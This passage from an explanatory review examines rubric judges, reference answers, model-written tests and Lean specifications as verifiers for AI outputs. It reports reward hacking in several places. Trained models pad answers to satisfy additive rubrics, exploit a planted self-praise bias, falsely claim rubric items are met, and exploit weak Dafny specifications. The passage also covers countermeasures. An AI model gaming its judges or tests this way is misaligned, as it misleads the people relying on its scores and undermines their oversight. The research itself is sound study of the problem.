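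The other problem remained with the stronger judge. The panel of three models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when it used the rubric, but without the rubric it chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for avoiding something, such as a false claim. The trained model's answers included more of what the rubrics listed, but they were also longer and contained more errors.

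In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training a 4-billion-parameter model on the sum of rubric items raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0, although a language model, not a physician, applied those criteria. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case. The paper attributes much of the decline to adding up the items. Suppose a medical rubric has ten equal items, one of which is to send the patient to emergency care. An answer that omits this advice but satisfies the other nine scores 0.9, while one that includes it and satisfies five others scores 0.6.

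The researchers could detect the problem before training by editing the untrained model's answers and measuring the change in reward. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than a harmless paraphrase did. A developer could run the same test on a rubric before using it to steer generation.

Their remedy sorts the items into a few groups and credits a group only if the answer satisfies every item in it. Each group also names a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8 and the rubric score to 35.0, but the untrained model still scored far higher on the physicians' criteria. Because the judge gives a single verdict on each group, it has to notice any missing item, the task at which Mahmoud and colleagues found judges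 weakest. A program could instead combine separate verdicts on each item, but the judge's mistakes would add up. If the judge independently recognises each satisfied item 95% of the time, a perfect answer passes a group of five only 77% of the time.

A model trained on a judge's verdicts can also learn to exploit the judge's biases. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave a bonus to answers that praised themselves. Training without the bonus raised a model's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with it lowered the score to 36.1. No hacking appeared in two of their eight combinations of task and bias, and they suspect that the model produced the rewarded behaviour too rarely for the bonus to reinforce it.

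*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that learned a similar trick without any planted bonus. The model increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when the requested derivation was missing. When these answers were regraded, the judge had to quote supporting text for each rubric item. A program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the answer, so the judge can no longer credit a passage that does not exist. The learned judge still has to decide whether the passage satisfies the item.

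### Reference answers

A judge can also compare each output with a reference answer, which gives it a fixed standard. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested this on pairs of responses that people had already compared. They used 11 open models as judges and mostly took the references from GPT-4o, a stronger model. With a standard prompt and no reference, the judges agreed with people on 72.3% of pairs on average. Agreement was 73.7% with the researchers' own prompt and no reference, and 79.1% with a reference and detailed instructions for using it. The reference helped less on summaries, where it raised agreement from 71.0% to 74.5%.

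References can also keep scores from bunching at the top. In preliminary tests for *QUEST* (2026), which describes an AI agent that writes research reports, removing the reference report caused about half of the responses to score close to the maximum. Best-of-N would then have little basis for choosing among them.

A learned judge may disregard the fixed reference it is given to compare answers with. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with wrong ones and told judges to grade against them. On science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about the same as guessing, while GPT-5's fell from 97.6% to 95.3%. The test is artificial, but a similar conflict can arise when a fact has changed since the judge's training. Some judges have also accepted blank answers even when the reference was correct.

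For steering, a reference that a person can write quickly is more useful than one from a stronger model. If the stronger model can write a good answer to the user's question, the user could simply take that answer. For the bus report, the reference could be one sentence: "Most of the rise came from the new route, and the free fares had little effect." The judge then only has to compare each draft with that sentence, which is easier than working out the main point of the report.

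### Tests written by a model

Much ordinary software has too few tests to check code well, so developers ask a model to write more. A program runs the tests, but the model has to predict the correct result for each input. If it predicts wrongly, the test may reject correct code.

A wrong test often does little harm to best-of-N, because it rarely favours a particular wrong program. If the right output is 12 and the test checks for 17, few faulty programs will return 17. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that this protection can fail when the tests are inaccurate, the task is ambiguous or the output has only two possible values. If the right output is "yes", a wrong test must check for "no", and every program that gets that input wrong will pass.

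How well generated tests work depends on the model that writes them. In *Learning to Solve and Verify* (2025), ranking an 8-billion-parameter model's programs by its own tests gave worse results than not ranking them. *Scoring Verifiers* (2025) found that ten tests written by stronger models could identify the best solution 79.1% of the time on one benchmark and 71.4% on another.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACES*, give more weight to tests that separate correct programs from wrong ones. They define the discriminative power of test $j$ as

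$$\delta_j = P(\text{pass} \mid \text{correct program}) - P(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong program})$$

If 90% of correct programs and 40% of wrong ones pass a test, its power is 0.5, the difference between the two rates. A test that every program passes has a power of zero, even if its expected result is right. Nobody knows which programs are correct, so the method sets aside one test at a time and ranks the programs by the others. If the programs near the top of that ranking also tend to pass the test that was set aside, that test gets more weight.

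With about 200 programs and 500 tests per problem, all written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, this weighting raised accuracy from 80.5% with equal weights to 84.2% on HumanEval, and from 69.5% to 74.4% on the more strictly graded HumanEval+. The theory assumes that, once we know whether a program is correct, its results on different tests are independent. This assumption fails if the model misreads the task in the same way when it writes the programs and the tests. The wrong programs will then pass the wrong tests, and the method may give those tests more weight.

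Running tests on a known correct solution is a much better way to filter them. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to catch wrong fixes for real software bugs, then ran each test on the correct fix. Of the 105 tests with a clear result, the correct fix failed 65. A language-model judge was little help in finding the good tests. Execution could check 61 of its verdicts that a test would catch a wrong fix, and only 31 of those were right. In later work with newer models, for 290 of 324 wrong fixes, Rajan found tests that the wrong fix failed and the correct fix passed. This filter works well for repairing training data and benchmarks, but a user with a new bug has no correct fix to run.

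### Formal specifications for ordinary code

A proof can cover every input, so it avoids the gaps between tests. In October 2026, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, described a system that produces such proofs for programs in the language Rust:

1. An AI agent writes a Rust program for a programming problem, and the program must pass the problem's reference tests.
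2. A tool called Aeneas translates the program into Lean, and the system confirms that both versions give the same outputs on the test inputs.
3. Another agent reads the problem and writes a theorem about what the translated program does.
4. The system freezes the file up to the end of the theorem's statement. A separate proving agent can change only the proof.
5. A program called Lean Comparator accepts the file only if it compiles without the placeholder `sorry` and relies only on axioms from an approved list.

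The proving agent may also prove that the statement is false, which can expose a mistake in the specification. With Anthropic's Fable 5 model and 30 minutes per statement, the system proved 1,054 of 2,000 sampled statements (52.7%). It proved 84.1% of those about edge cases, such as empty inputs, but only 31.0% of explicit contracts, which set out what a program requires and guarantees. The same system had proved 669 of the 672 competition problems in PutnamBench.

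Nearly all the other statements in the sample remained unresolved. A program can be correct even if no proof is found, so a search that kept only proved programs would discard some correct ones.

The frozen statement and the approved axioms prevent many of the cheats that LongCat's model found, but the statement itself may still be flawed. Suppose a specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in increasing order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and Lean will accept a proof that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same elements as the input.

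*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* reports that training on Dafny tasks raised the verified reward from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because the model exploited weak specifications. In a new run that excluded the weak tasks and let the model revise its code, the reward rose only from 9.7% to 31.1%. Specifications are also hard for people to write. According to the thesis, expert mathematicians once spent a month translating the statement of a single theorem into Lean.

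### Has the learned judge only moved?

Each approach leaves something for a model or a person to judge.

| Approach | What a program does | What remains a judgement | When that judgement happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Adds up the verdicts and checks items such as length | The choice of items and most verdicts | Items before the search, verdicts on every output |
| Reference answer | Little beyond storing the reference | The reference and the comparison | Reference before the search, comparison on every output |
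| Model-written tests | Runs the code | The expected results and the choice of inputs | Before the search |
| Formal specification | Checks the proof and the axioms | Whether the statement captures the request | Before the search |

The argument that these hybrids still depend on a judge, just at a different step, is strongest for rubrics and reference answers. The judge evaluates every output, so each new sample is another chance for it to mistake a bad output for a good one, and nobody can review its judgments on thousands of drafts. Even a highly accurate judge doesn't assess qualities that the rubric leaves out.

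The objection is weaker for tests and specifications. A search can exploit their gaps, but a person can look for those gaps once, before the search begins. The exact part is also much larger, because a proof can cover inputs that no reviewer would have thought of. But this works only for requirements that someone can state precisely, and nobody has a formal definition of a summary's main point.

Rubrics still have an advantage over a single overall score, because a developer can see which item an output failed and can have a program check some of the items. For the bus report, the program can check length, figures and quotations. The judge still has to compare each draft's main point with the user's sentence, but the user can check the winning draft against that sentence in a minute.
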